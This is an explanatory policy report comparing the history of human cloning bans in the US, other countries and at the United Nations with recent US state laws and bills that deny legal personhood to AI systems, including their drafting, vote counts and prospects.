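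California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reports that the votes fell through because Brownback and Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, could not agree on procedure. Daschle wanted the Senate to vote on Brownback's bill first. Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill lost, some of its supporters would then vote for the narrow ban to pass some restriction. He offered to accept Daschle's order if he could propose amendments to the narrow ban, but Daschle turned him down.

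Brownback's fear implies that he thought a narrow ban might have passed the Senate, and he preferred no vote to that risk. Russo reported in *Cloning ban delayed* that Brownback tried days later to add a cloning amendment to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate on the bill, which shut out unrelated amendments.

Bush's 18-member bioethics council, which did not face elections, divided in the same way. In July 2002 it unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning, but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reports that two of the ten had no ethical objection to the research and had changed their votes to allow more time for discussion. Brownback and his Democratic co-sponsor, Mary Landrieu, also tested support for a moratorium that summer. Too few senators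 backed it, perhaps because even a temporary halt would have stopped the research that opponents of the moratorium were trying to protect.

The Senate's 60-vote requirement is a more likely reason that Congress did not ban cloning than Daschle's control of the schedule. From January 2003 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and the Senate still took no vote on a total ban. Without a recorded vote, nobody can be sure how many senators would have blocked the bill.

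Four years after the stalemate, Congress passed a related ban in 36 days. In June 2006 Senator Rick Santorum introduced a bill against "fetus farming", which meant starting a pregnancy in order to harvest tissue, or growing a human embryo in an animal's womb for its tissue. The bill did not affect stem cell research. Both chambers passed it on 18 July, the Senate by 100 votes to none, and Bush signed it the next day. That same week, a bill to widen federal funding for stem cell research passed the Senate by 63 to 37, but Bush vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. Senate leaders had scheduled the bills as a package, which helped the uncontroversial one pass. Still, Congress had failed to ban cloned babies, and it easily banned something equally unpopular once the bill did not restrict the disputed research.

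The cloning deadlock shows that agreement on the core of a ban is not enough when the bill would also settle a dispute over a related practice and opponents have many chances to block it. It doesn't show that Congress is incapable of passing bans quickly. For a bill on AI personhood, a forecaster would want to know which other practices its wording covers and who depends on them.

### International declarations and the European treaty

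Countries reached agreement on the earliest international texts by leaving out research cloning. In November 1997, nine months after the news about Dolly, UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on the human genome by acclamation. Its Article 11 ruled out practices that violate human dignity, such as reproductive cloning. The declaration did not mention research cloning and was not legally binding.

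The protocol that 19 countries signed in January 1998 is a binding treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It forbids, without exception, any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. But it leaves each country to define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean only a person who had been born, so under the Dutch reading the treaty did not cover research cloning.

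Britain and Germany both opposed cloning children, but they declined to sign the protocol because of objections to the 1997 convention on biomedicine that it added to. Only countries that had signed the Council's convention could join the protocol. The convention was too strict for Britain because it forbids creating human embryos for research, which British law allowed under licence. Germany thought the convention too lax, particularly because it permitted some research on people unable to consent, and German law already protected embryos more strictly.

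### The same split at the United Nations

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty banning only reproductive cloning. They recognised that a wider ban could not win general agreement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The United States and Costa Rica then pressed for a treaty against all human cloning. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that this broader treaty would have been stricter than American domestic law.

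By autumn 2003 governments at the United Nations were considering two drafts. Costa Rica's had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy and Spain. Belgium's had 14, including Britain, China and Japan. Belgium's draft would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. Supporters of Costa Rica's draft objected to giving countries that choice. According to a United Nations summary of the October debate, Tanzania's delegate argued that a partial ban would implicitly authorise scientists to create embryos and destroy them.

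On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone work on the cloning convention for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* shows that all 14 sponsors of Belgium's draft voted for the delay. They had called a ban on reproductive cloning urgent, but they voted to wait, presumably because they expected the larger group to win a vote on the total ban. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

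No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. In October 2004, according to the United Nations (2004) record of the debate, Britain's ambassador said that Britain would neither negotiate nor sign a convention that banned research cloning. Belgium's delegate added that a total ban would leave out the countries whose laboratories mattered most. Singapore's delegate complained that an "all-or-nothing attitude" had paralysed the talks for three years. Monaco wanted a total ban but would have accepted a treaty on reproductive cloning, and Austria was willing to negotiate the narrower ban first, but too few governments took such middle positions to break the deadlock.

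Governments gave up on a treaty in November 2004 and turned to a declaration drafted by Italy. The final text asks countries to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Supporters of research cloning could read the phrase as allowing it, while opponents could read it as condemning all cloning. Russia's delegate voted for the text but hoped countries would still allow research cloning. Britain's delegate said he could not in good faith support wording that others might take as a call for a total ban.

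The negotiators even disagreed about Article 11, which UNESCO's members had adopted without a vote eight years earlier. In February 2005 Belgium proposed quoting it in the declaration, and 59 countries voted in favour and 47 against, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). By then, condemning only reproductive cloning could look like permission for cloning in research.

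The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it. Countries' votes did not always match their own laws. Canada and Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding text on which countries disagreed, and Canada's delegate regretted that the vote had deepened the divisions.

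### What was different in other countries

*Variations and Voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed the rules on cloning in thirty countries and found that recent laws agreed only in banning reproductive cloning. A little over half of the countries did not permit research cloning, and the rest either allowed it or might have. Disagreement about research cloning was therefore normal around the world. The United States was unusual because this disagreement also prevented a national ban on reproductive cloning.

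The Center for Genetics and Society attributes the lack of a US ban to the strength of the abortion conflict and the biotechnology lobby in the United States. In *Morality Politics in Western Europe*, Engeli, Green-Pedersen and Larsen (2012) offer a related explanation, based on a comparison of countries including Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain. They argue that issues such as abortion, euthanasia and stem cell research become major party conflicts where parties already divide into religious and secular camps. The party votes on Weldon's bill look like that kind of conflict. But such theories explain why people fought over embryo research better than they explain why the fight also sank the ban on cloned children. Explaining the ban's failure requires looking at institutions.

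In Britain, a regulator already licensed embryo research, so researchers had little reason to resist a ban on implantation. Opponents of embryo research lacked the votes to hold up such a ban until they got a wider one. The government controlled the timetable in the House of Commons, so it could push through the Act of 2001, which created a single offence, and leave research cloning for later. In the United States, fertility clinics and private laboratories had no comparable licensing system, so legislators considering a cloning bill had to argue about embryo research as a whole.

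**Germany**, by contrast, had already banned cloning for research as well as reproduction in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990. Its constitution opens with the protection of human dignity, and its Constitutional Court held in 1975 that the state must protect life before birth. The memory of Nazi medicine also made many Germans wary of treating human life as research material. Once the ban was law, anyone wanting to permit research cloning would have needed to get a new law through parliament. The difficulty of doing so kept the ban in place, just as a similar difficulty kept the United States Congress from passing one.

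Federal systems had mixed results. In Canada, criminal law is a national power, and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills. The country's 2004 Act forbids anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique". Congress probably had the necessary power too. The New Atlantis argues that it could have banned cloning under its authority over interstate commerce, or withheld research funds from states that allowed it. But American federalism also let each camp win in the states where it had the votes, which may have eased the pressure for a national compromise. By The New Atlantis' count, seven states had total bans and ten had narrow ones by 2015.

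**Australia** had a harder constitutional problem than the United States, because its national parliament has no general power over crime or medical research. In April 2002 the national, state and territory leaders agreed to pass matching laws to solve this. The government's first bill combined a ban on cloning with rules for research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, and the research rules divided members of every large party. In August the House of Representatives split the bill in two, which let members vote for the cloning ban whatever they thought of the research. Both bills became law that December.

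## What did the cloning bans forbid, and which parts lasted?

Most cloning bans outlawed one step, putting a cloned embryo into a womb, and many defined cloning by the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. No legislature is known to have voted to let people clone children, but two American states lost their bans because the laws had expiry dates. Rules on research cloning were loosened in some cases and tightened in others, though less often than one might expect.

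### Six statutes compared

The British entry below is the Act of 2001, which Parliament has since replaced.

| Place | Forbidden act | How the law identifies a clone | Heaviest penalty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy; creating a cloned fetus | By technique, and separately by genetic likeness | Civil: $1 million for organisations, $250,000 for individuals, or twice the profit | Research falls outside the definitions |
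| Michigan | Creating a cloned embryo | By technique | 10 years in prison and a $10 million fine | Research and cell therapies that don't involve creating a cloned embryo |
| Rhode Island (expired) | Nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy; splitting an embryo to make identical people | By technique | Civil, same amounts as California | Research, fertility treatment, natural twins |
| Virginia | Creating, implanting or possessing a clone; shipping one for implantation | By technique | Civil: $50,000 per incident | Cloning DNA, cells, tissues or animals; gene therapy |
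| Britain (2001) | Placing the embryo in a woman | Any embryo not created by fertilisation | 10 years in prison and an unlimited fine | Research falls outside the offence |
| Japan (2000) | Placing the embryo in the womb of a woman or an animal | By technique, with some human–animal embryos listed separately | 10 years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen | Government guidelines cover research |

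Michigan's law applies at an earlier stage of cloning than Britain's or Japan's did. Under the Michigan Compiled Laws section *Human cloning; prohibited acts; exception; violation of subsection (1)*, a scientist breaks the law by cloning a human embryo in the laboratory, even if no one plans a pregnancy. In Britain and Japan, the crime was transferring the embryo to a womb.

Virginia's ban is harder to interpret because it forbids creating "a human being" by nuclear transfer but never says whether an embryo is one. Published surveys therefore disagree about whether research cloning is legal there. The Code of Virginia's *Human cloning prohibited; civil penalty* section also forbids anyone to "possess the product of human cloning". The drafters probably meant to include embryos, since a laboratory can possess a frozen embryo but nobody can possess a child.

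Penalties for nearly the same act vary widely. Under the Michigan Compiled Laws, the civil penalty is a flat $10 million, on top of any criminal sentence. California sets only maximum amounts, and Abel pointed out that a fine of less than a dollar would technically comply. California did not make cloning a crime, but a clinic that tried it would lose its business licence.

Rhode Island may have attached the penalties for human cloning to the wrong section of its law. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (1998) sets fines for violating the chapter's first section, which states the law's purpose, but the ban is in the second. When legislators revised the chapter in 2013, they updated the preamble's count of the years molecular biology had been used in medicine from "twenty (20)" to "more than thirty (30)", but left the penalty section unchanged. A judge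 would probably have applied the fines to the ban despite the mistake.

Most of the exceptions protect work that people were already doing. Rhode Island's law allows in vitro fertilisation unless someone specifically intends to produce a genetic copy of another person, and it exempts any procedure that happens to result in natural identical twins. Michigan's research exception is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only research that the ban does not prohibit.

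### How a cow's egg got around the law

California's first ban defined cloning as moving a nucleus into "a human egg cell", so it would not have covered anyone who used a cow's egg to clone a person, as Abel noticed within months. By 19 January 1998, less than four months after the ban, newspapers were reporting that scientists at the University of Wisconsin had put the DNA of sheep, pigs and monkeys into emptied cow eggs and grown early embryos.

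California legislators closed this gap in 2002. The California Health and Safety Code's *Section 24185* (2024) now refers to "a human or nonhuman egg cell", wording that took effect in January 2003, almost five years after the news from Wisconsin. Andrews (2004), in *Legislators as Lobbyists*, a survey of state laws for President Bush's bioethics council, found the same gap in the cloning laws of Louisiana and Arkansas, even though Arkansas passed its law in 2003, after California had amended its own. Japan had already banned implanting embryos made from a human nucleus and an animal egg in 2000.

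A ban that defines a clone by its genes can also fail to cover cloning. Several state bills banned making a "genetically identical" person, but a clone usually isn't genetically identical to the person cloned, because its mitochondrial DNA comes from the egg. Other bills allowed for this difference by adding the word "virtually" before "identical".

Some definitions of cloning were far too broad. In *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely*, Greely (2002), a Stanford law professor, told a Senate committee that several bills defined cloning as the "replication" of a person by growing a cell through the egg, embryo, fetal and newborn stages. Unless "replication" has some special meaning, this definition also covers ordinary reproduction. New Jersey enacted it two years later, as quoted by The New Atlantis. Greely also mentioned a Florida bill that banned creating a "second genetic duplicate" of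 a person, a wording that presumably left the first duplicate legal.

Leaving the terms vague is risky too. Andrews describes four cases in which federal courts struck down state limits on research with embryos or fetuses because the laws did not make clear what counted as an experiment, so doctors could not tell what was illegal. Massachusetts bans "reproductive cloning" without defining it. That ban is harder to challenge than the older laws, since the phrase has a fairly settled meaning and no ordinary medical treatment resembles it, but a defendant could still argue that it is too vague.

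To get around the drafting problem, California's advisory committee on cloning, which included Greely, proposed that the legislature ban the result, a fetus "substantially genetically identical" to someone already born. A state agency would define the methods in more detail as the science changed. The legislature added this to the existing definition, so California now has both.

Illinois and Missouri took a simpler approach. To start a pregnancy, they ban putting anything into a uterus except the product of a human egg fertilised by human sperm. Drafters who use this wording don't have to predict how someone might clone a person, but they risk banning treatments that nobody has invented yet. Britain adopted a strict version in 2008 and gave ministers the power to make exceptions for inherited mitochondrial disease. In 2015 Parliament approved regulations under that power to allow mitochondrial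 donation, in which doctors move nuclear DNA from one woman's egg or embryo into another's so that the child does not inherit faulty mitochondria.

### Embryo models grown from stem cells

Embryo models are the current test of these definitions. They are clusters of stem cells that organise themselves into something like an early embryo, without sperm or egg. In 2023 a team led from the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew human models that resembled an embryo about 14 days old. Scientists can turn an adult's skin cells into suitable stem cells, so a model can carry a living person's nuclear genes. Nobody has shown that a model could become a baby. If one made this way did, the child would be a clone in the ordinary sense, but made without nuclear transfer.

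Someone who implanted such a model would face very different laws from state to state:

- **Michigan, Virginia and Rhode Island's expired law** would probably miss it, because their definitions require nuclear transfer or, in Rhode Island, the splitting of an embryo.
- **California** would miss it under the older definition but could catch it under the newer one, once there was a fetus.
- **Illinois and Missouri** would catch it on transfer to the uterus, since no sperm had fertilised an egg.
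- **Connecticut** might catch it before anyone implanted anything. Its law forbids inducing a living person's full set of genes to develop beyond the start of gastrulation, the stage at which the embryo forms its main layers of tissue. The New Atlantis called this definition bizarre, but it does not depend on an egg or on any particular method. It might also catch researchers who have no interest in making babies.

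Sonfield saw this kind of difficulty coming in 2002, when he warned that bans on one technique might not stop scientists from using another.

So far, much of the regulation of embryo models has come from guidelines. In August 2025 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, revised its guidelines to call for appropriate oversight of all three-dimensional human embryo models. The guidelines prohibit placing a model in a human or animal womb, and the revision added a prohibition on growing one outside the body to the point where it might survive. They have no legal force of their own. A voluntary code that British researchers adopted in 2024 also forbids transfer to a womb. Australia's regulator could rely on a statute that defines an embryo partly by its capacity to develop. It decided that one type of model, made at Monash University in Melbourne, counted as an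 embryo, so work on it required a licence.

### Three bans with expiry dates

Five state cloning bans were in force in February 2002. The bans in Michigan and Virginia covered research cloning and were permanent. Those in California, Louisiana and Rhode Island covered only reproductive cloning and were due to expire in 2003.

**California** used its five years as planned. Its 1997 law required the state to appoint an expert committee, which first met in May 1999. According to Greely, the 12 members disagreed widely at first and argued until the day before they delivered their report in January 2002. All five recommendations were unanimous. Every member thought cloning too dangerous for the child. A large majority would have banned it even if it were safe, although they couldn't agree on why. The committee recommended a ban with no expiry date, so that anyone who wanted to allow cloning would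 have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

California's permanent ban on reproductive cloning passed the state Senate 22 to 5 in May 2002. California Healthline's *Senate Approves Bills to 'Make Permanent' Ban on Reproductive Cloning* reports that the Republicans who voted against it objected that it did not ban research cloning. One of them proposed an amendment to outlaw all cloning, but it lost 20 to 12. Governor Gray Davis signed the ban that September, together with a bill protecting stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos, according to California Healthline's *Davis Signs Legislation To Bolster Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Therapeutic Cloning*. The same disagreement over research cloning stopped Congress from passing a ban, but in California the legislators willing to allow such research had a majority.

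Louisiana let its ban expire, for reasons that are unclear. Andrews lists two Louisiana bills from 2002 and 2003 that would have banned reproductive cloning. One would also have banned research cloning, so disagreement over research may have prevented the renewal. By 2015 the state had barred public funding for nuclear transfer but still had no law directly forbidding anyone to clone a child with private money.

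**Rhode Island** renewed its ban in 2002 but did not renew it again before it expired on 7 July 2010. A bill introduced in the state Senate in March 2013 would have restored the ban retroactively. The version that passed, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2013), dropped the retroactive wording and became law on 15 July, three years and eight days after the old ban expired. It set a new expiry date of 7 July 2017. The Rhode Island General Laws' *Sunset clause* section still gives that date and lists no later amendment, so the state appears to have had no ban since then.

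A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators reconsider a law. It did so in California, where the law also created a committee and gave it a deadline a year before the ban expired. Rhode Island's 1998 law set an expiry date but did not provide for a review, and a date alone seems mainly to give legislators a chance to forget the issue.

### Did limits on research loosen while the ban on cloned children held?

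According to the usual summary of cloning law, the ban on cloned children lasted but the limits on research did not. This summary fits some places well.

| Place | Ban on cloning a child | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permanent from 2003 | Protected by statute in 2002 and by the state constitution in 2004 |
| Iowa | Kept when the law was rewritten in 2007 | Banned at first, legal from 2007 |
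| Australia | Kept | Banned in 2002, legal under licence after a 2006 amendment |
| Japan | Kept | Allowed for limited purposes from 2009 |
| Britain | Replaced by a wider ban under a 2008 Act | Legal under licence throughout |
| Michigan | Kept | Still banned |
| Virginia | Unamended since 2001 | Unclear since 2001 |

Australia banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2002. The law required an independent review, which recommended allowing research cloning under licence. Parliament approved the change in a free vote in 2006, by 34 votes to 32 in the Senate and 82 to 62 in the House of Representatives. Implanting a cloned embryo remained a crime with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

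The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 repealed Britain's emergency cloning ban of 2001 but still prohibited reproductive cloning. It allowed doctors to implant only a "permitted embryo", meaning broadly one made from an ordinary egg and sperm with unaltered genes.

The pattern mostly fails in the American states. Of the eight states (counting Virginia) whose first ban covered both kinds of cloning, seven still banned both in 2015, and Iowa had loosened its law. Two of the seven, Oklahoma and Arizona, had passed their bans only in 2009 and 2010. Minnesota's legislature voted for a total ban in 2011, but the governor vetoed it. Of the ten states that first banned only reproductive cloning, Louisiana had lost its ban by 2015 and Rhode Island's was due to expire. So the stricter, more disputed laws survived better than the popular ones, probably because none of the first narrow bans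 was permanent.

Michigan's ban on human cloning survived a 2008 referendum in which voters loosened the rules on embryo research. The state's law had been among the strictest in the country, and the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Proposal 2008-02* (2008) said that a yes vote would bring Michigan into line with 47 other states. The measure let scientists take stem cells from embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the patients' consent and within 14 days of the first cell division. But it opened by stating that it would not "alter Michigan's current prohibition on human cloning" (Michigan Constitution, *Human embryo and embryonic stem cell research*). That prohibition includes research cloning, which some of the scientists who stood to benefit from the measure might also have wanted.

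The measure passed by 2,521,026 votes to 2,271,083, or about 53 percent in favour, according to the Mackinac Center's *Michigan Constitution of 1963 / Article I § 27*. A switch of 125,000 votes would have defeated it. The sponsors presumably thought they could not win if opponents could call it a cloning measure. If so, public support for the popular part of Michigan's ban was also protecting the disputed part.

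### Why the bans stayed on the books

The bans may have lasted because they were right and legislators never got a reason to change their minds. According to the Congressional Research Service, a National Academies panel recommended in January 2002 that a national ban be reconsidered within five years, but only if there was compelling new evidence on safety and a national discussion suggested that a review was warranted. The safety problem remains, but it was just as serious in Louisiana and Rhode Island, which let their bans expire. The merits of the bans can therefore explain why nobody campaigned for repeal, but not why only some of them survived.

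A better explanation for why the narrow bans lasted is that fertility clinics and laboratories could carry on as before, so they had no reason to spend money lobbying for repeal. This explanation works less well for Michigan, where the ban restricts researchers and has lasted since 1998.

The bans also lasted because nobody who seriously wanted to clone a child could do it. Greely supported a ban but doubted that it was essential. He thought that professional condemnation, the risk of lawsuits and the Food and Drug Administration's questionable claim to authority would stop "all but the most reckless physicians". As a rough check, more than thirty states had no ban on reproductive cloning in 2015, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned child in any of them. The difficulty of cloning probably did more than the law to prevent it. Legislatures therefore never had to deny a safe procedure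 to infertile couples with a sympathetic case, which is when pressure for repeal would be likely to start.

The bans that survived differ from those that did not mainly in whether they stayed in force if legislators did nothing. Virginia's law has lasted a quarter of a century without an amendment, and nobody had to defend it. Rhode Island's needed a majority to renew it every few years, and twice the renewal came late or not at all. When estimating how long an AI personhood ban will last, it makes sense to check for an expiry date before looking at opinion polls.

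Rhode Island's cloning chapter is still in the state's code, but a bracketed note next to the ban reads "Expires July 7, 2017". The *Cloning of human beings prohibited* section of the Rhode Island General Laws defines a nucleus, an oocyte and a somatic cell, and lists the research that the ban does not affect.

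## What have legislatures done about AI personhood so far?

Four American states have passed laws meant to keep AI systems from counting as persons: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Two of the four only define the word "person", which is one reason published counts disagree. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills, but none has become law.

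These bills are a tiny share of the AI bills American legislators propose. The Center for Tech Responsibility and ACLU (2026) collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, dating from 2023 to mid-April 2025.

### The four laws

| State and bill | Introduced | House vote | Senate vote | Became law | Passage time | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | 1 March 2022 (first hearing) | 50–17 | 30–5 | 31 March 2022 | 30 days | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
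| North Dakota HB 1361 | 2023 session | – | – | 2023 | Within one session | A general definition of "person" |
| Utah HB 249 | 16 January 2024 | 58–11 | 19–6 | 20 March 2024 | 64 days | Governmental entities "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
| Tennessee SB 837 | 4 February 2025 | 93–2 | 26–6 | 23 April 2026 | 443 days | "Person" does "not include artificial intelligence" |

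**Idaho** had to rewrite its bill almost at once. According to Liebman, the first version, HB 647, denied personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Because human beings are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object, the bill could be read literally as denying legal personhood to people and companies. The replacement, HB 720, put "nonhuman" before "animals" and added a sentence protecting companies and municipalities. The drafters of Florida's 1997 cloning bill made a similar mistake and nearly outlawed the routine copying of human DNA. HB 647 also declared an emergency, although its sponsor knew of no campaign for nonhuman personhood in Idaho.

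**North Dakota's** bill originally went further than Idaho's. It would have prohibited granting personhood, "or any right personhood entails", to the same four categories and also to corporations and governmental entities. Without those rights, a company could hardly own a building or sue a customer, which may be why the legislature replaced the prohibition with a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

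**Utah's** law defines "personhood", which Idaho's does not. The definition covers the legal rights and obligations of an individual and those of any other kind of person, so an AI system in Utah can have neither the fuller personhood of a human being nor the limited personhood of a company. The state Senate passed the bill without debate on 15 February 2024, 16 days after the House.

**Tennessee**'s bill took 443 days, but for most of that time nobody was working on it. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, shows the House version going to a subcommittee on 10 February 2025 and next appearing on a calendar on 25 February 2026. The bill took another 57 days from then. A two-year session had likewise kept Michigan's neglected cloning bill alive until Richard Seed's radio interview, but Tennessee had no single event like that. In January 2026, the sponsors promoted their bill in Tennessee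 House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) by citing several stories, including a robot that a company had named as chief executive and a candidate in Wyoming who wanted an AI system to hold office.

FastDemocracy notes that the Tennessee bill originally also defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", but the enacted law defines only "person". Legislators may have dropped the other definitions because a statutory definition of "life" could affect abortion law. In LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837 Latest Draft* (2025), "person" includes a corporation, firm, company or association, but not AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine".

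### Why the counts differ

Sources that appeared within a few months of one another count two, three or four laws.

- **Two.** *Legal Personhood of Potential People* mentions only Idaho and Utah. So did Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, an opinion piece that appeared on 2 April, three weeks before Tennessee's bill became law.
- **Three.** Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, added North Dakota in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. He still listed Tennessee among the states with pending bills.
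- **Four.** Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola, in AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), counted all four in September and described each of them as a ban on AI legal personhood.

Counts differ on Tennessee because of timing, and on North Dakota because of a disagreement about what to call a ban. Liebman leaves out North Dakota's law because it is a rule for interpreting the word "person" in other statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. That distinction is sensible, but it also excludes Tennessee's law, which is a definition too. As of December 2026, a strict count of prohibitions is therefore still two, while a count that includes definitions is four. Counting three after April 2026 requires a reason to treat North Dakota and Tennessee differently. One possible reason is that Tennessee's definition names AI and rules it out, while a definition that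 merely failed to mention AI would do much less.

Counts of states with bills differ because of omissions and timing. Rost counted "at least nine": Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Oklahoma, Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Alexander and Caviola counted twelve since 2022. They describe a bill in Wisconsin that Rost left out, and Terjesen and Ryall mention one in Pennsylvania. Kentucky would add another, because a legislator there announced her proposal two weeks after the count of twelve appeared.

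Sources disagree about when Idaho and Tennessee enacted their laws. Alexander and Caviola place Idaho's enactment in "late 2022", but the legislative history that Liebman assembled shows the governor signing the bill on 31 March of that year. The difference matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a law from late that year would look like a reaction to it. For Tennessee, LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* and the law firm Orrick both give 23 April 2026, but AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting the governor's action three days later.

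### From rivers and animals to AI alone

The early bills included AI almost as an afterthought. Their sponsors were mainly worried about campaigns to give legal rights to animals, lakes and rivers, and they added AI to the list of things barred from personhood. A forerunner, passed in Florida in 2020, barred local governments from granting legal rights to any part of the natural environment but did not mention AI. Idaho's 2022 law did include AI, and Utah's list had eleven items, among them "atmospheric gases", "an astronomical object" and "weather".

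In Washington state, AI was included in such a bill without any event involving AI. In November 2024, voters in the city of Everett approved a measure giving legal rights to the Snohomish River. About three months later, Rost recounts, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill to deny legal status to a range of nonhuman things. This is one of the few personhood bills with a clear trigger event, the Everett vote. The bill covered AI because AI was on the list Abell used.

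Since 2025 more of the bills have dealt with AI alone. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin declare AI systems non-sentient and list things they may not do or be. Ohio's HB 469 is typical. According to Clark's (2025) summary, it would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from marrying, holding management or staff roles in a company, or owning real estate or other assets. Missouri's HB 1462, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, has a similar clause on spouses and domestic partners. Wisconsin's AB 959 would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal right or responsibility.

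Bills like these combine all three kinds of law that a comparison with cloning must distinguish. The denial of personhood is a status ban, and the statement about sentience is a non-sentience declaration. The rule against appointing an AI system as a manager is close to an act ban, because a board of directors could break it by making a specific appointment, and someone could prove the violation.

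That rule is also the part most likely to affect a business soon. None of the four enacted laws settles whether AI agents without legal personhood may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. Alexander and Caviola suggest that someone could set up such a company and see what happens, but Ohio's bill would make that unlawful.

The Ohio bill's definition of AI, as quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, is very broad. It covers any program or device that can imitate human thinking, for instance by learning or solving problems, and it accepts "rules-based logic" as a method, so an old chess program would qualify. This breadth does no harm in a clause about personhood, since nobody wants to make a chess program a person. It could cause trouble in a clause about company roles, where a court would have to decide whether software that approves invoices or schedules shifts holds a staff role.

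### How the wording spread

Legislators copied much of this text from one another. In the clearest case, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use the same eleven categories and the same definitions as Utah's law, according to Rost.

The bills that deal only with AI also share wording. Ohio's bill denies that AI systems can have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The official summary of Missouri's bill contains the same phrase, and Alexander and Caviola find the same language in Wisconsin. Three drafters working separately would be unlikely to choose "similar traits of living beings", which has no established legal meaning.

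North Dakota's 2023 bill seems to have been based on an early draft of Idaho's bill. Its list began with environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects, the same four categories in the same order as Idaho's. It also mistakenly omitted the word "nonhuman" before "animals", as did the draft that Idaho's sponsor withdrew after a few days.

State legislatures often copy each other's bills, and because every bill is on a public website, copying does not prove that anyone organised a campaign. It does mean that a forecaster can learn less from the number of bills. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all deny personhood to weather, and the three states did not come up with that provision independently. Their bills are better treated as three copies of one text, which has so far become law only in the state where it started.

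The newer bills got more support in some votes. In the lower houses, 75 percent of members voting supported Idaho's bill and 84 percent supported Utah's. Tennessee's bill and an Oklahoma bill, which both left out rivers and animals, each got 98 percent. Liebman counted only three Democrats in favour and 34 against in Idaho and Utah combined. Tennessee's 93 votes must have included many Democrats, because Republicans hold only about three-quarters of the seats in that chamber. Members who want rights for a lake have a reason to oppose Utah's bill that doesn't apply to Tennessee's.

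The state senate votes do not fit this pattern. Tennessee's Senate passed its bill with 81 percent, less than the 86 percent in Idaho and not much more than the 76 percent in Utah. With so few votes to compare, the safest conclusion is that a bill confined to AI can face almost no opposition in a lower house, as has happened twice.

### The bills that did not pass

| State | Kind of bill | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
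|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (HB 3546) | AI only | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026 | Died in the Senate |
| Missouri (HB 1462 and others) | Both AI only and Utah's list | Not enacted | Dead |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | AI only | Not enacted | Dead |
| Washington | Utah's list | Not enacted | Dead |
| South Carolina | Utah's list | Not enacted | Dead |
| Pennsylvania | AI personhood | Still pending in April 2026 | Session ended on 30 November |
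| Ohio (HB 469) | AI only | Introduced in September 2025 | Lapses at the end of the month unless passed |
| Kentucky | AI only | Announced in September 2026 | Planned for the 2027 session |

Most of these bills expired when their legislative sessions ended. By September, only four states had laws, and the regular sessions in Oklahoma, Missouri, Wisconsin, Washington and South Carolina were over. The legislatures elected in November cannot take up their predecessors' bills, so a sponsor who wants to try again in 2027 will need to file a new one, a small obstacle when the text is this short. Most cloning bills failed the same way, and several states passed a ban years after their first attempt.

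Oklahoma came closest. Representative Cody Maynard, who filed the bill in early 2026, argued that AI is a man-made tool and "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He said people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether such systems were sentient. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Only two House members voted against the bill, but the Senate let it die.

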